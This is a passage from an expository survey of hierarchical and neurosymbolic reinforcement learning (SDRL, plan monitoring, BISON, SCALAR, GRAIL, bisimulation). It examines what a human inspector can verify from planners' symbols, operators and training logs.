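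In MAXQ, HAMs and ALisp, a person writes the hierarchy. Dietterich acknowledged that MAXQ can't learn this structure and hoped that later research would automate the work. The names Get and Put are readable because he chose them before training. Like the name of an option built from an operator, they describe only the condition at which the subtask stops. An inspector can learn from the values how much reward to expect from Get, if training has estimated them well, but not whether the designer divided the task sensibly. Readable names don't show this either, since the robot that alternates between two rooms forever has one for each of its subtasks.

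## How the planner and the controllers work together

A MAXQ system learns from reward which subtask to call next. A planner can instead work out the order of subtasks beforehand from its operators, but the operators don't show whether a network can carry them out. Systems with a plan layer therefore run in a cycle, using the controllers' successes and failures to make new plans. An inspector can learn more from a record of the whole cycle than from a single plan, because the record shows what the system tried and abandoned.

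### One cycle of SDRL

Lyu and colleagues' system, SDRL, has a planner, a controller for each subtask and a meta-controller that scores the subtasks. Its main test was the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs down to a key, brings it back up and opens a door. This takes more than 200 primitive actions. The player earns 100 points for the key, 300 for the door and nothing for the steps in between.

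At the start of each cycle, a hand-built program finds the explorer, the skull, the ladders and the platforms on the screen. The labelling function then uses their positions to decide which symbols are true. The symbols record which of six locations the explorer is at and whether he has the key.

An off-the-shelf solver then searches for a plan, a sequence of symbolic states with an operator leading from each state to the next. SDRL turns each transition into an option. For the transition from "middle platform, no key" to "lower right ladder, no key", the option can start on any screen that fits the first description and stops on any screen that fits the second.

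The controller for this option is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching a state that matches the second description and −1 if the explorer loses a life. It takes the whole screen as input, whereas RePReL's controllers take a reduced state. It plays until it reaches a matching state or runs out of steps, and it learns from stored experience during play.

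SDRL then works out ε, the share of the last 100 episodes in which the controller succeeded. The meta-controller uses it to score the subtask g:

$$r_e(s,g) = \begin{cases} -\psi & \text{if } \varepsilon < 0.9 \\ r(s,g) & \text{if } \varepsilon \ge 0.9 \end{cases}$$

Normally r(s,g) is the reward the environment gives during the subtask. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lyu and colleagues set it to −10 for every subtask, to encourage short plans, and set the penalty ψ to 100. A plan of seven reliable subtasks then has a total score of −70. If one of the seven succeeds in only 89 of its last 100 episodes, it scores −100 instead of −10. The total drops to −160, and the planner may now find a higher-scoring plan that avoids that subtask. Neither −10 nor −100 depends on the game's points, so an inspector can use these scores to see which subtasks the controllers can do, but not what the subtasks are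 worth.

The meta-controller uses the scores to learn a long-run value for each link, and the sum of these values is the quality of the plan. In the next cycle, the planner's only goal is a plan of higher quality. It isn't given the goal of opening the door, and in a taxi experiment, the lack of a fixed task goal eventually led SDRL to stop delivering the passenger. Untried links start with a very high value so that the planner will include them and the system can test whether they work. An early plan is therefore often a test of such links, and an inspector shouldn't assume it is the best way to the key that the system knows.

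The cycle ends when the solver can't find a better plan. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the meta-controller's learning converges, the final plan is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a higher total score. The proof concerns only the choice among subtasks, so it doesn't show that any of the controllers is good.

The 0.9 rule is some evidence that they are, but it checks each subtask separately. If seven subtasks each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all of them pass and the whole plan still fails more often than not (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The rule can also combine different situations into one rate. One subtask covers the trip from the lower left ladder to the lower right ladder both with and without the key. Suppose 90 of the last 100 trips were without the key and all succeeded, while the ten with the key all failed. The subtask would pass with a success rate of exactly 0.9. An inspector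 could separate the two cases using a log of the individual trips, but not using the rate alone.

### The result in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2019 this game was still a hard test for deep reinforcement learning, and a standard deep Q-network often scored 0 on it. Lyu and colleagues ran SDRL ten times. After about 0.5 million samples (steps of play), it first found a plan that collected the key, and at about 1.5 million it reached the room's full score of 400. The comparison system, hDQN, a hierarchical network from 2016 that ties each subtask to an object on the screen, still couldn't reach 400 reliably at 2.5 million samples. Part of SDRL's lead may come from the hand-written model it started with, which described the room's locations and the routes between them.

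There were 13 subtasks. The controllers learned ten of them, and the final plan used seven.

| Subtasks | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–7: platform to lower right ladder, to lower left ladder, to key, back the same way, then to the door | Learned and used in the final plan |
| 8: lower right ladder to the left of the skull | Reached a success rate of 0.9, then fell to 0 |
| 9: left of the skull to the key; 10: platform to the door without the key | Learned but not used |
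| 11–13: lower right ladder straight to the key, the same trip back, and lower right ladder straight to the door | Never learned |

Lyu and colleagues blame the collapse of subtask 8 on the instability of deep Q-networks. The subtask is still listed as learned in their results table, but it is missing from the final plan. Only the graph of success rates over time shows that the controller worked before it failed. Even the success rate is slow to reflect such a failure. If a controller with a perfect record suddenly starts failing every time, its rate doesn't drop below 0.9 until the eleventh failed episode. After training, the rule gives no protection unless someone keeps recording successes and failures.

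SDRL gives an inspector the sequence of plans, a success curve for each subtask and the learned value of each link, which is a good record by the standards of the field. But Lyu and colleagues measured only scores and success rates against the number of samples. They write that "interpretability is a qualitative metric" and offer their graphs as evidence that SDRL is interpretable. They didn't test whether a person with this record could predict what the explorer would do, or find a faulty controller.

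### Turning a plan into instructions

Unlike SDRL, the system by Illanes and colleagues lets the user state the goal. In their office world, the user might ask for delivered-coffee and delivered-mail. The planner returns get-coffee, get-mail, deliver-coffee, deliver-mail, and the system uses this plan to decide which controllers may run.

The designer gives each operator a stopping condition, and the system creates one option for each distinct condition. The system also writes the option's reward function, which is the environment's own rewards plus a possible bonus for meeting the condition. The option for get-coffee stops when the robot has coffee. Both deliveries stop when the robot is at the office, so they share an option. If an inspector sees deliver-coffee and deliver-mail in a log, both names refer to the same network, which was rewarded in training for walking to the office, with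 or without coffee.

Every step of experience trains all the options, not just the one that is running. A controller can therefore change even when no plan is using it, so a test result from earlier in training may no longer apply.

The simplest way to follow the plan is to run its options in order. Once deliver-coffee has brought the robot to the office, deliver-mail stops immediately, and the log contains a mail delivery that took no steps. This is harmless here because the robot hands over everything it is carrying when it reaches the office.

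A fixed order wastes steps when the mail is closer than the coffee, so Illanes and colleagues also use partial-order plans, which keep only the necessary constraints. The robot has to get each item before delivering it, which leaves six of the 24 possible orders. At each point the plan supplies the operators that are allowed next, and a meta-controller picks one. Their meta-controller is a learned policy that sees the full state, including the robot's location, and chooses options, whereas SDRL's only scores them. An inspector can tell from the plan why the robot got the coffee before delivering it, but the reason it fetched the mail first lies in the meta-controller's learned values.

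Accidents can make part of a plan unnecessary or impossible. To deal with this, the system works backward from the goal and calculates what must be true for each remaining part of the plan to succeed. This calculation is called regression. At each step it removes from the list of requirements whatever the operator achieves and adds the operator's preconditions. For the sequential plan above, it gives these requirements:

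| Remaining plan | What must already be true |
|---|---|
| deliver-mail | delivered-coffee, have-mail |
| deliver-coffee, deliver-mail | have-coffee, have-mail |
| get-mail, deliver-coffee, deliver-mail | have-coffee |
| the whole plan | nothing |

The monitor reads the current symbols and continues with the shortest remaining plan whose requirements hold. If the robot walks over the mail on its way to the coffee, it picks up both, and the monitor skips get-mail. If the robot later loses the coffee, the monitor goes back to the start. An inspector can check each of these jumps against the table if the labelling function read the state correctly.

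The evaluation measured reward against training steps on four tasks in each of two worlds. On the last office task, the partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about 10 steps of the best route. A meta-controller that could choose any option at any time needed at least 1.8 million to do as well, though it eventually came within 5 steps. Q-learning without options found the best route after 3.85 million. The plan made learning much faster, but its final route was slightly longer. It helped less where the operators were wrong. In the Minecraft-like world, where wood can turn into planks by accident, the partial-order plan without monitoring did no better than the meta-controller that could choose any option. The graphs don't show how well each option performed its own task.

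### When failures change the model

In SDRL a failure lowers the value of a subtask, and in the office world it moves the robot to another point in the plan. Neither changes the operators the designer wrote. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes InK, a system that corrects the planner's model instead.

In InK, the planner has a map of a maze, and the controller is a network that learned to reach nearby targets in a space with no walls. At the start, the planner treats every move on the map as possible. It finds a route with D*, an algorithm that recalculates the route whenever the map changes, and sends the controller to the first point on that route. A monitor tracks the attempt. If the controller can't reach the point, the planner removes that move from the map and finds a new route.

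The corrected map depends on the controller as much as on the maze. A move may be missing because there is a wall or only because this network failed to get past a corner, and a move still on the map may be one the controller has never tried. To tell these cases apart, an inspector needs a count of the attempts and failures behind each entry.

In the hardest of three mazes, InK first reached its goal after 209 steps on average. RGL, a method that learns a complete map before it starts planning, needed 17,456 with the same controller. Once RGL had finished its map and InK had practised on 75 goals, the two were close, at 70 and 58 steps per trip, though the results varied a lot between runs. Correcting the map along the way therefore saves a great deal of exploration. The experiments measured steps and running time, so they don't show how closely the corrected map matches the walls.

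A planner can also start with a list of all the worlds it might be in. One experiment used a 10-by-10 grid crossed by a horizontal wall with a single gap. The wall could be in any of eight rows and the gap in any of ten places, which makes 80 possible worlds. Each move, blocked or not, rules some of them out. Planning over the remaining worlds made the average route about 16% shorter than with D*. The shrinking list would be a good record for an inspector, because it shows which worlds the planner has ruled out at each step. But it is only reliable if the original list included the actual world.

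### Newer controllers under the same cycle

Other recent systems keep the basic cycle but change other parts. *Empowering Generalization for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Planning* (Yang, Das and colleagues, 2025) removes the meta-controller. Its system, PEARL, trains a single network to pursue the first subgoal in the plan. When the network reaches that subgoal, PEARL labels the new state and plans again if necessary.

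PEARL also learns its labelling function. An encoder network translates the screen into symbols, and a decoder network translates the planner's next subgoal into a target that the controller can use. PEARL keeps adjusting the decoder during training, so what the word "key" in a plan means to the controller can change. To find out what it meant at a particular time, an inspector would need a copy of the decoder from that time.

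On the first two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, PEARL reached an average reward of 800 after about 20,000 episodes, outperforming hDQN and a three-level system that, unlike PEARL, has a meta-controller. Yang and colleagues attribute this to PEARL's simpler structure. But PEARL also uses a different labelling function and a shared network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the structure. They also report success rates for four subgoals, which are more useful to an inspector than the total reward. They had to retrain the controller when they moved an object to the left, although a plan such as "get the key" stays the same wherever the key is.

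Baheri and Alm (2025) use a transformer as the controller in *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*. It predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a token that represents the current operator. If an operator fails, the planner can make a new plan. They measured success rate, number of steps and reward in small grids with keys and locked doors, where some moves failed at random. With one key and one door, a transformer without a planner also did fairly well. With several keys, doors and items to collect, it almost never finished, while the version with a planner had moderate success.

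Baheri and Alm attribute the remaining failures to very long plans, where the controller's small errors add up. They bound the total error by treating the errors of different operators as independent, which seems doubtful because a controller that stops in an awkward place makes the next operator harder to carry out. Long plans are also a problem for the reader. The operators include moves between individual grid cells, so a plan can be nearly as long as the list of actions it is supposed to summarise.

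### Rules that choose skills without a plan

NEXUS, from Emunds and colleagues, has no plan. Its rules choose a skill afresh at every time step. In the fully symbolic version for Seaquest, they are:

- Surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard.
- Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
- Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
- Otherwise, fight.

When rules select the skills, the log can record the active skill at each step and the rule that selected it. This fully explains the choice but doesn't predict its result. When a planner chooses pickup(p1), it predicts that the passenger will be in the taxi afterward, and the log will show if that is false. The rule-based entry "surface, because oxygen is low" stays correct even if the submarine never reaches the surface, so an inspector has to supply her own test, such as whether the oxygen level rises within the next hundred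 steps. The test also has to allow for interruptions, because the rules can switch to another skill at any moment.

Emunds and colleagues tried to measure how readable the rules in NEXUS are. NEXUS has four rules with four conditions in total and checks three conditions per decision on average. NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose primitive actions, has 16 rules with 46 conditions and checks about 24 per decision. These counts leave out everything that NEXUS hands over to its neural skills. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to explain only why the system selects a skill and what it trained the skill to do. They leave a study with human readers for future work.

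They also measured game scores and progress toward the goals in each game's manual, such as the number of divers rescued. After training, they removed the enemies from Seaquest. The two versions with rules improved, while the version with a neural network instead was less robust. They attribute this to the rules no longer selecting threat-handling skills when there are no threats. This result is better evidence than the rule count that the readable layer influences the submarine's behavior.

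Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, build rules that keep some of a plan's predictions. Their system, BISON, starts from demonstrations of robot tasks and labels the states in them. It then uses regression, as the office robot's monitor does, to work out what had to be true before each operator. Finally it replaces the particular objects with variables. For carrying an object to its goal location, the result is four rules:

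| Priority | If the robot is | It should |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holding the object at the goal location | place it |
| 2 | holding the object somewhere else | move to the goal location |
| 3 | at the object, with its hand free | pick it up |
| 4 | somewhere else, with its hand free | move to the object |

BISON uses the lowest-numbered rule whose condition holds. In this example, the rule's number is also the number of operators left before the object is in place. If the log reads 4, 3, 2, 1, the delivery went as expected. A jump from 2 back to 3 suggests that the robot dropped the object.

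Chen and colleagues trained BISON on demonstrations with three objects, then measured success rates and computing time with up to ten objects in eight simulated environments. The planning systems in the comparison used the same type of controller, so differences in their results mostly reflect the layer above it. In a factory environment where objects jump to new places at random, two systems that planned only once never succeeded. With replanning, they succeeded in 59% and 51% of episodes, compared with 62% for BISON. BISON's average success rate across all eight environments was 79%.

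The rules alone solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute, but with the controller, the success rate was between 54% and 65% in four of the eight environments. Chen and colleagues report that failures often occurred when the controller met situations unlike those in its demonstrations. In such an episode, the log may record the right operator at every step even though the robot fails to carry it out.

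## Where the symbols come from

BISON's rules are readable because each condition is a short phrase such as "holding the object". Each phrase has to be chosen, and the labelling function has to detect when it is true. Symbols can come from a person, from the options themselves or from a language model, and the source determines what an inspector has to check.

### Symbols that a person writes

When a designer writes the symbols, the inspector knows what each one is supposed to mean, so she mainly has to check the labelling function. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge, has-key becomes true when the rectangle around the explorer overlaps the rectangle around the key. Neither figure fills its rectangle, so the corners can overlap when the explorer jumps past without touching the key. The symbol would then be true even though the game hasn't given him the key.

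The rule also fails when he does take the key. The key disappears from the screen, so his rectangle has nothing to overlap and has-key becomes false. A designer might fix this by making has-key true when the key disappears after an overlap. But then a near miss counts as a pickup if the detector fails to detect the key for a single frame.

In a learning system, the same symbol also determines when the controller receives its pseudo-reward. A controller like SDRL's would earn 1 point for making the rectangles overlap, so if brushing past the key is quicker than collecting it, training will favour brushing past. Its success rate could reach 100%, because the same faulty symbol is used to count successes. The plan would then send the explorer to a door he can't open. The inspector would see a perfect record for the key subtask and repeated failures for the door subtask, and would probably suspect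 the door controller when the fault lies in the key subtask.

In this game she could catch the error by comparing has-key with the score, which rises by 100 when the explorer actually gets the key. Few symbols have an independent signal like that. To check "at the lower right ladder", somebody has to look at a sample of screens.

### Symbols that follow from the options

In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014), Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez started from a fixed set of options and asked which symbols a planner would need to put them in sequence. They showed that it needs symbols for the states where each option can start and the states each option leads to, and that these symbols are enough. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), they defined a symbol as a name for both a test and the set of states that pass it.

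A robot might have one option for opening a cupboard and another for picking up the bottle inside. Suppose opening always leaves the door at an angle between 70 and 90 degrees, and the robot can start reaching for the bottle whenever the angle is at least 60. The planner first checks that every state the robot might be in now belongs to the opening option's start set. It then computes that option's image, the set of states in which the option might end, and checks that they all belong to the bottle option's start set. Here they do, so the robot can always carry out the plan. If the door sticks at 55 degrees even once in a thousand attempts, the check fails.

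Konidaris and colleagues built a robot that learned a symbol from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. The symbol was true when a cupboard door was open, though nobody had told the robot to distinguish open doors from closed ones. The planner needed the symbol to determine whether the robot could pick up a bottle.

The all-or-nothing check is too strict for real robots, so in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (2015) they replaced the sets with probabilities. Eff(o₁) is the distribution over states in which the first option ends, and Pre(o₂, s) is the probability that the second option can start in state s. The probability that the second can follow the first is then:

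$$G(o_1,o_2) = \int \text{Pre}(o_2,s)\;\text{Eff}(o_1)(s)\;ds$$

Suppose the door ends at 80 degrees on 90% of attempts and at 55 degrees on the rest. The bottle option can certainly start at 80 degrees, and the robot estimates a 0.3 probability that it can start at 55 degrees. The probability that the bottle option can start after the door opens is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. If the robot can certainly start opening the cupboard, this is also the probability that it can execute the two-step plan.

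An inspector should be careful with the 0.93 because it combines two kinds of uncertainty. The 10% is how often the door sticks. The 0.3 reflects the robot's lack of experience with doors at 55 degrees, since the option either can or can't start in any particular state. More practice might change the 0.3 to 0 or 1, but the door would stick just as often.

### The subgoal property

The calculation used the same distribution of door angles regardless of where the robot stood when it began. This is valid only if the option has the subgoal property, which means that where it ends doesn't depend on where it starts. If Im(o, Z) is the distribution of end states when the start states follow the distribution Z, the property is:

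$$\text{Im}(o,Z) = \text{Eff}(o) \quad \text{for every } Z$$

With this property, the planner can treat "has just opened the cupboard" as a complete description of the robot's situation. The option just executed fixes the next option's entry distribution (the distribution over detailed states in which the plan starts it), whatever came earlier. The planner therefore needs only one probability for each ordered pair of options, and it multiplies these to find the probability of executing a long plan. If an option's end state still depends on its start state, the same symbol can cover situations with different chances of completing the plan, and the multiplication can give the wrong answer.

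*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) notes that the property is common in robotics, where feedback controllers correct for differences in the starting position, but that a given option may well lack it. The taxi's pickup(p1) lacks it because the taxi ends up wherever the passenger was waiting. Splitting the option into four, one for each marked location, solves this. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) splits a door-opening option the same way, into one subgoal option for each door. Konidaris and colleagues call finding such partitions a major challenge in practice.

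Even after the split, the fetch leaves the other passengers where they were, so the full end state still depends on the start. An abstract subgoal option allows for this dependence. It sets some variables to values that don't depend on the start and leaves the others unchanged. This is the STRIPS assumption applied to the detailed state, and the robot can test it by comparing the variables before and after each run.

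The robot learns the start symbols by classifying states in which an option could or couldn't run, and the effect symbols by estimating the distribution of the option's end states. The symbols describe what the controllers did in the data, so an inspector has more reason to trust their predictions than a designer's guess, as long as nobody retrains the controllers afterward. But the method doesn't give the symbols readable names, and the researchers had to visualise the door symbol to see what it meant. It also has no symbols for the route an option takes between its start and end states.

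*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) works in the opposite direction, learning skills from given symbols, and avoids relying on the subgoal property. Each skill has an operator, a neural policy that aims at a detailed target, and a sampler that proposes targets. An inspector could log the sampled target, which is more specific than a symbol such as Grasped(robot, stick).

### Operators that a language model writes

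A language model can supply readable operators without a designer, but they start out as guesses. Ada, the system in *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023), tests these guesses and keeps an operator only if it has appeared in enough plans and its controller has reached the subgoal in a large enough share of them. This removes operators that don't work but doesn't correct those that are nearly right.

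*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revises the operators. Its test world is Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The language model reads the game's instructions and proposes skills, giving each one's effects and then its preconditions. For a stone pickaxe, it might list two wood, three stone and a nearby table as preconditions. The system discards skills whose preconditions it can't reach or whose effects it can already achieve. The model then writes code that detects success and code that gives the controller its reward.

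To train a new skill, the system first uses a planner to run the skills that should make the new skill's preconditions true, then starts reinforcement learning from there. After the first successes, the language model receives the symbols at every step from start to finish and compares them with the operator it proposed. If the model changes the operator, the system discards the partly trained controller and restarts training. The system also requests a revision from the model when training fails.

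The steps in between matter because a controller can compensate for a wrong precondition. Suppose an iron pickaxe needs three iron, but the operator's precondition requires only two. Most attempts fail, but in a few the player finds a third piece nearby and succeeds. The start and end states of those runs alone suggest that two iron is enough, but the full record shows the player picking up the third.

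The model first generated 12 operators for collecting a diamond, of which 8 passed the filters. Together they required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Three revisions corrected the amounts. Watching the plan succeed would never have revealed this mistake, because a player with too much wood can still make a pickaxe. To find out what a skill needs, an inspector has to look at what it used or try it with less.

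The table gives success rates in percent after a billion frames of play, averaged over five runs. The saved states let training restart at the point where a skill's preconditions first hold.

| Version | Collect a diamond | Eat a plant | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCALAR | 88.2 | 91.7 | 9.1 |
| Without saved states | 88.2 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Without saved states or revision | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
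| Best system without SCALAR's skills | 46.9 | 55.3 | 0.0 |

Revision made the clearest difference for the plant. It takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the player has to sleep, eat and drink in the meantime, which the game's manual doesn't mention. Most of the rise from 0% to 9.1% in the mines came from the saved states, although Zabounidis and colleagues credit revision with all of it.

The best evidence for SCALAR's revised operators comes from changing the recipes. When an iron pickaxe needed two iron instead of one, SCALAR's success rate at collecting diamonds was 5.4% with the old operator and 86.1% with the revised one. When the recipe for an iron sword changed instead, which isn't needed to collect diamonds, the rate stayed near 88% with or without revision. So the preconditions affect what the player does, and the system can repair them when they are wrong.

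Some parts of the operators are still weakly tested. The success check covers only what should become true, such as having the pickaxe, and doesn't check that the skill used up only the listed materials. A skill also joins the library once it succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 90% in SDRL, so a skill in the library may be unreliable.

SCALAR partly makes up for unlisted side effects by training skills in sequence and letting later rewards influence earlier skills. The skill for collecting iron learns not to grab the ore if that would leave the player badly hurt beside an enemy. This makes the plan more likely to work, but the operator lists only the iron, not the reason for the caution. The skill's behaviour also depends on which skills followed it in training, so testing it alone reveals less about it than testing a MAXQ subtask alone would.

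### Naming an option after finding it

In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a language model after the system has found an option. Their agent first explores at random until a symbol changes. It learns an operator from the symbols before and after the change, trains an option to reproduce that change, and asks the language model for a label.

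In the office world, the symbols record whether the robot has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. If they change from (1,0,0,0) to (0,0,1,0), the model returns the label act(coffee, office). The prompt limits the model to a few permitted words and includes the previous label so consecutive labels fit together.

This label contains less evidence than it seems to. The language model is not given the robot's route. The four values show that the robot had coffee, but not that it began at the coffee machine, which the model gets from the previous label.

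SCALAR assigns names before training, so the training runs can show that an operator is wrong. Yao and colleagues' labels summarise past changes, and an inspector would need new runs to test them. The operator learned with each label is more useful to the inspector because it predicts which symbols will change next time. In both systems, people supply the basic symbols and the program that detects them. If has-key is wrong in the way described above, a language model will write or revise operators from false evidence.

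### Useful symbols and understandable ones

A system can also keep a human word and learn when to apply it. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) does this for words such as "left of" in three Atari games. Its agents choose moves by rules such as "go right if left of a ladder", without a planner, but a plan layer's labelling function also has to determine when a word applies. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder helps only if the player is on the same platform. In Skiing, the player has to react before reaching a flag, so the useful meaning is closer to "left of the flag and uphill from it".

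Training for reward alone doesn't ensure that a word keeps its meaning, and the agent might even swap left and right. Shindo and colleagues therefore had a language model write a generic function for each word. A small neural network learned the word's meaning from reward, with a penalty for differing from that function at points on a 49-by-49 grid of relative positions. In most runs, the penalty could shrink during training.

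In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, the agent scored 910 or 1,112 with the generic functions alone, depending on the language model, and 1,280 with meanings learned from reward alone. Combining the two raised the score to 3,625 in the better version, close to the 3,683 of an agent with expert-written meanings. The agent improved as its meanings moved away from the generic ones. Some of these changes made the words more accurate for the game, but others made them wrong. In some runs, "left of ladder" was true even when the player was on a different platform, and "on ladder" was biased toward the top of the screen, probably because the largest reward was there. These errors usually appeared when the penalty was too weak.

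In the full game, Shindo and colleagues froze the symbols' meanings and added a neural policy that shares control with the rules. Their results suggest that a high score is poor evidence that the symbols have their intended meanings. In Kangaroo, the highest-scoring GRAIL agent scored 8,155 points but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert-written meanings. In Seaquest, the expert version had the highest score but never rescued all the divers, while one GRAIL version did so about once per episode.

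*What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (Pan, Liu and Mao, 2026) treats a good symbol as a choice that makes the rest of the planning problem easy to solve, and brings in human words only at the end. A robot pushing a block might have two good plans, one that pushes from the inside and one from the outside, with only bad plans between them. A solver that improves its plan in small steps can get stuck near the worse of the two. If a symbol fixes the side first, the solver only has to search one region.

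Their method cuts the space of possible plans into regions and scores each plan by a cost. A region is acceptable if, from any starting plan in it, the solver can get within a margin τ of the region's lowest cost without climbing more than τ above the lowest cost it has reached so far. If sampled plans show that a region fails this condition, the method adds a cut. Solving every region and taking the lowest-cost result then gives a plan within τ of the best one overall, provided the regions meet the condition. For neural cost functions, the method checks the condition only on sampled plans.

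A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, then labels the robot's behaviour in each region, for example as "pushing from outside". Pan and colleagues tested the labels by fixing a symbol and checking whether the robot behaved as requested. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the robot succeeded in every trial and showed the requested behaviour in 94% of trials for one preference and all trials for the other. In the block-pushing task, it showed the requested behaviour in 75% and 81% of successful trials. An inspector who relied on the block-pushing labels would be wrong in about a fifth to a quarter of successful trials, but she would know the error rate.

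Useful symbols and understandable ones may overlap more than GRAIL's results suggest. In another pushing task, Pan and colleagues examined 127 yes-or-no distinctions people had written into nine versions of the problem. The distinctions that their symbols preserved more often also mattered more for success and more often had a clear meaning for people. This result from one task gives some reason to think that people name distinctions that matter for planning. Longer plans could still be hard to read, because the block-pushing task needed four symbols for a 4-step plan and eight for a 16-step plan.

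### Subtasks in plain language

Some robot systems drop the symbols and have a language model write each subtask as an ordinary phrase, such as "heat the egg". The phrase is easier to read than an operator, but it doesn't specify when the robot may start, how hot the egg should be, or what else may change.

Ada produces both a list of steps and a set of operators, and comparing them shows what the list lacks. For the instruction to bring a hot egg to the table, its language model first writes a list of steps that includes heat-object, which at that point has only a name and some objects. The model then writes an operator that requires a microwave at the right location and an egg in the robot's grasp, with isHot as the effect. An inspector can check each precondition and effect against a run if the labelling function can detect it. Wong and colleagues also found that using the model's list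 of steps directly as the plan was less accurate than giving the operators to a planner.

A system that uses plain language can include part of this information elsewhere. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, combines a language model's suggested steps with learned estimates of which steps the robot can carry out. Such an estimate serves much the same purpose as Pre(o, s), so an inspector could test it by counting how often the robot succeeds when the estimate is high. The estimate doesn't describe the state after the step, so she would have to write the effects herself. If the robot then fails her test, the controller may be bad, or she may have understood "heat the egg" differently from the people who trained it.

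## When an abstraction preserves rewards and transitions exactly

A symbol such as in-taxi(p1) groups many detailed states together, and the planner treats them as a single state. The planner loses no accuracy if all the states in a group respond to each action in the same way. Bisimulation defines this condition precisely. The idea comes from the study of concurrent programs, where researchers wanted to know when two processes behave alike, and Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) applied it to MDPs.

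### Two conditions on a group of states

A state abstraction is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions, for every action a and every group G:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a)$$

$$\sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

The reward condition requires two states in the same group to give the same expected reward. The transition condition requires them to have the same probability of moving into each group, though they may move to different states within it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives "model-irrelevance abstraction" as another name for a grouping that meets both conditions, and Kokel and colleagues call it model-agnostic.

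The definition is circular because whether two states belong together depends on how the other states are grouped. The usual solution is to start with large groups and split them until both conditions hold.

Suppose a taxi has a passenger aboard and can be in one of four places, plus a fifth state for a finished job:

| State | Driving leads to | Reward for driving |
|---|---|---|
| far | north or west, with equal probability | −1 |
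| north | near | −1 |
| west | near | −1 |
| near | done | 19 |
| done | done | 0 |

The 19 is the usual 20 for a delivery, minus 1 for the move. The taxi can also wait in place, for a reward of -1, or 0 once the job is done.

Sorting the states by reward gives three groups: {far, north, west}, {near} and {done}. Driving takes the taxi into {near} from north and west but not from far, so the first group splits, giving {far}, {north, west}, {near} and {done}. North and west still have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group, so the splitting stops. Driving from the far state leads randomly to north or west in the detailed model, but in the grouped model it always leads to {north, west}.

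This procedure finds the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest groups. The first split separates only states with different rewards, which can't share a group in any bisimulation. If the splits so far haven't separated any states in the same bisimulation group, each current group is a union of bisimulation groups. States in the same bisimulation group then have equal chances of reaching each current group, so the next split keeps them together too.

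Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted this kind of algorithm from automata theory. Their version can work from a model described by variables, without listing every state. More recently, Mohagheghi and Salehi (2025), in *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, made such methods faster for verifying systems with random behaviour.

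An inspector can also start Dean and Givan's algorithm from any grouping. If she starts from the planner's symbols, the result never mixes states with different symbols. A bisimulation based on rewards alone can mix them. For example, if the taxi could finish at a hospital or an airport for the same reward, it would merge the two, since nothing more happens at either. She can also check whether the symbols were detailed enough by seeing whether the algorithm splits any of the starting groups. If she starts from "passenger aboard" and "delivered", it immediately splits the first group, because driving earns 19 from the "near" state and −1 from the other three.

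Even a small difference between states can break exact bisimulation. If ice at west makes the taxi slip and stay put once in a hundred attempts, north and west can no longer share an abstract state. Approximate versions, which the next section covers, allow small differences like this.

### Why the values stay the same

A short proof shows that a bisimulation preserves optimal values. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with V₀ = 0 for every state and repeats this update:

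$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

At the start, all states in a group have the same value. Suppose this is still true after k updates, and write V_k(G) for the value that the states in G share. The sum over next states then becomes a sum over groups:

$$\sum_G V_k(G) \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The transition condition makes this sum the same for every state in a group, and the reward condition does the same for R(s,a). The states in a group therefore still share a value after the next update. The updates converge to the optimal values when γ is below 1, so the optimal values are also equal within each group. The same calculation solves the smaller MDP whose states are the groups, so an action that is best for a group is best in each of its states. With γ = 0.9, near has value 19, north and west each have value −1 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.1,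 and far has value 13.49.

Besides values, an inspector can use a bisimulation to compute the probability of every possible sequence of groups and the expected reward at each step, given the starting group and the sequence of actions. The results are the same whichever state in the group the taxi started from.

She could also define equivalence from the records, counting two states as equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same distribution of observations from both. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compare this definition with bisimulation in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* and show that how the two relate depends on what is observable. So if she sees only part of the state, two states with matching records may not be bisimilar.

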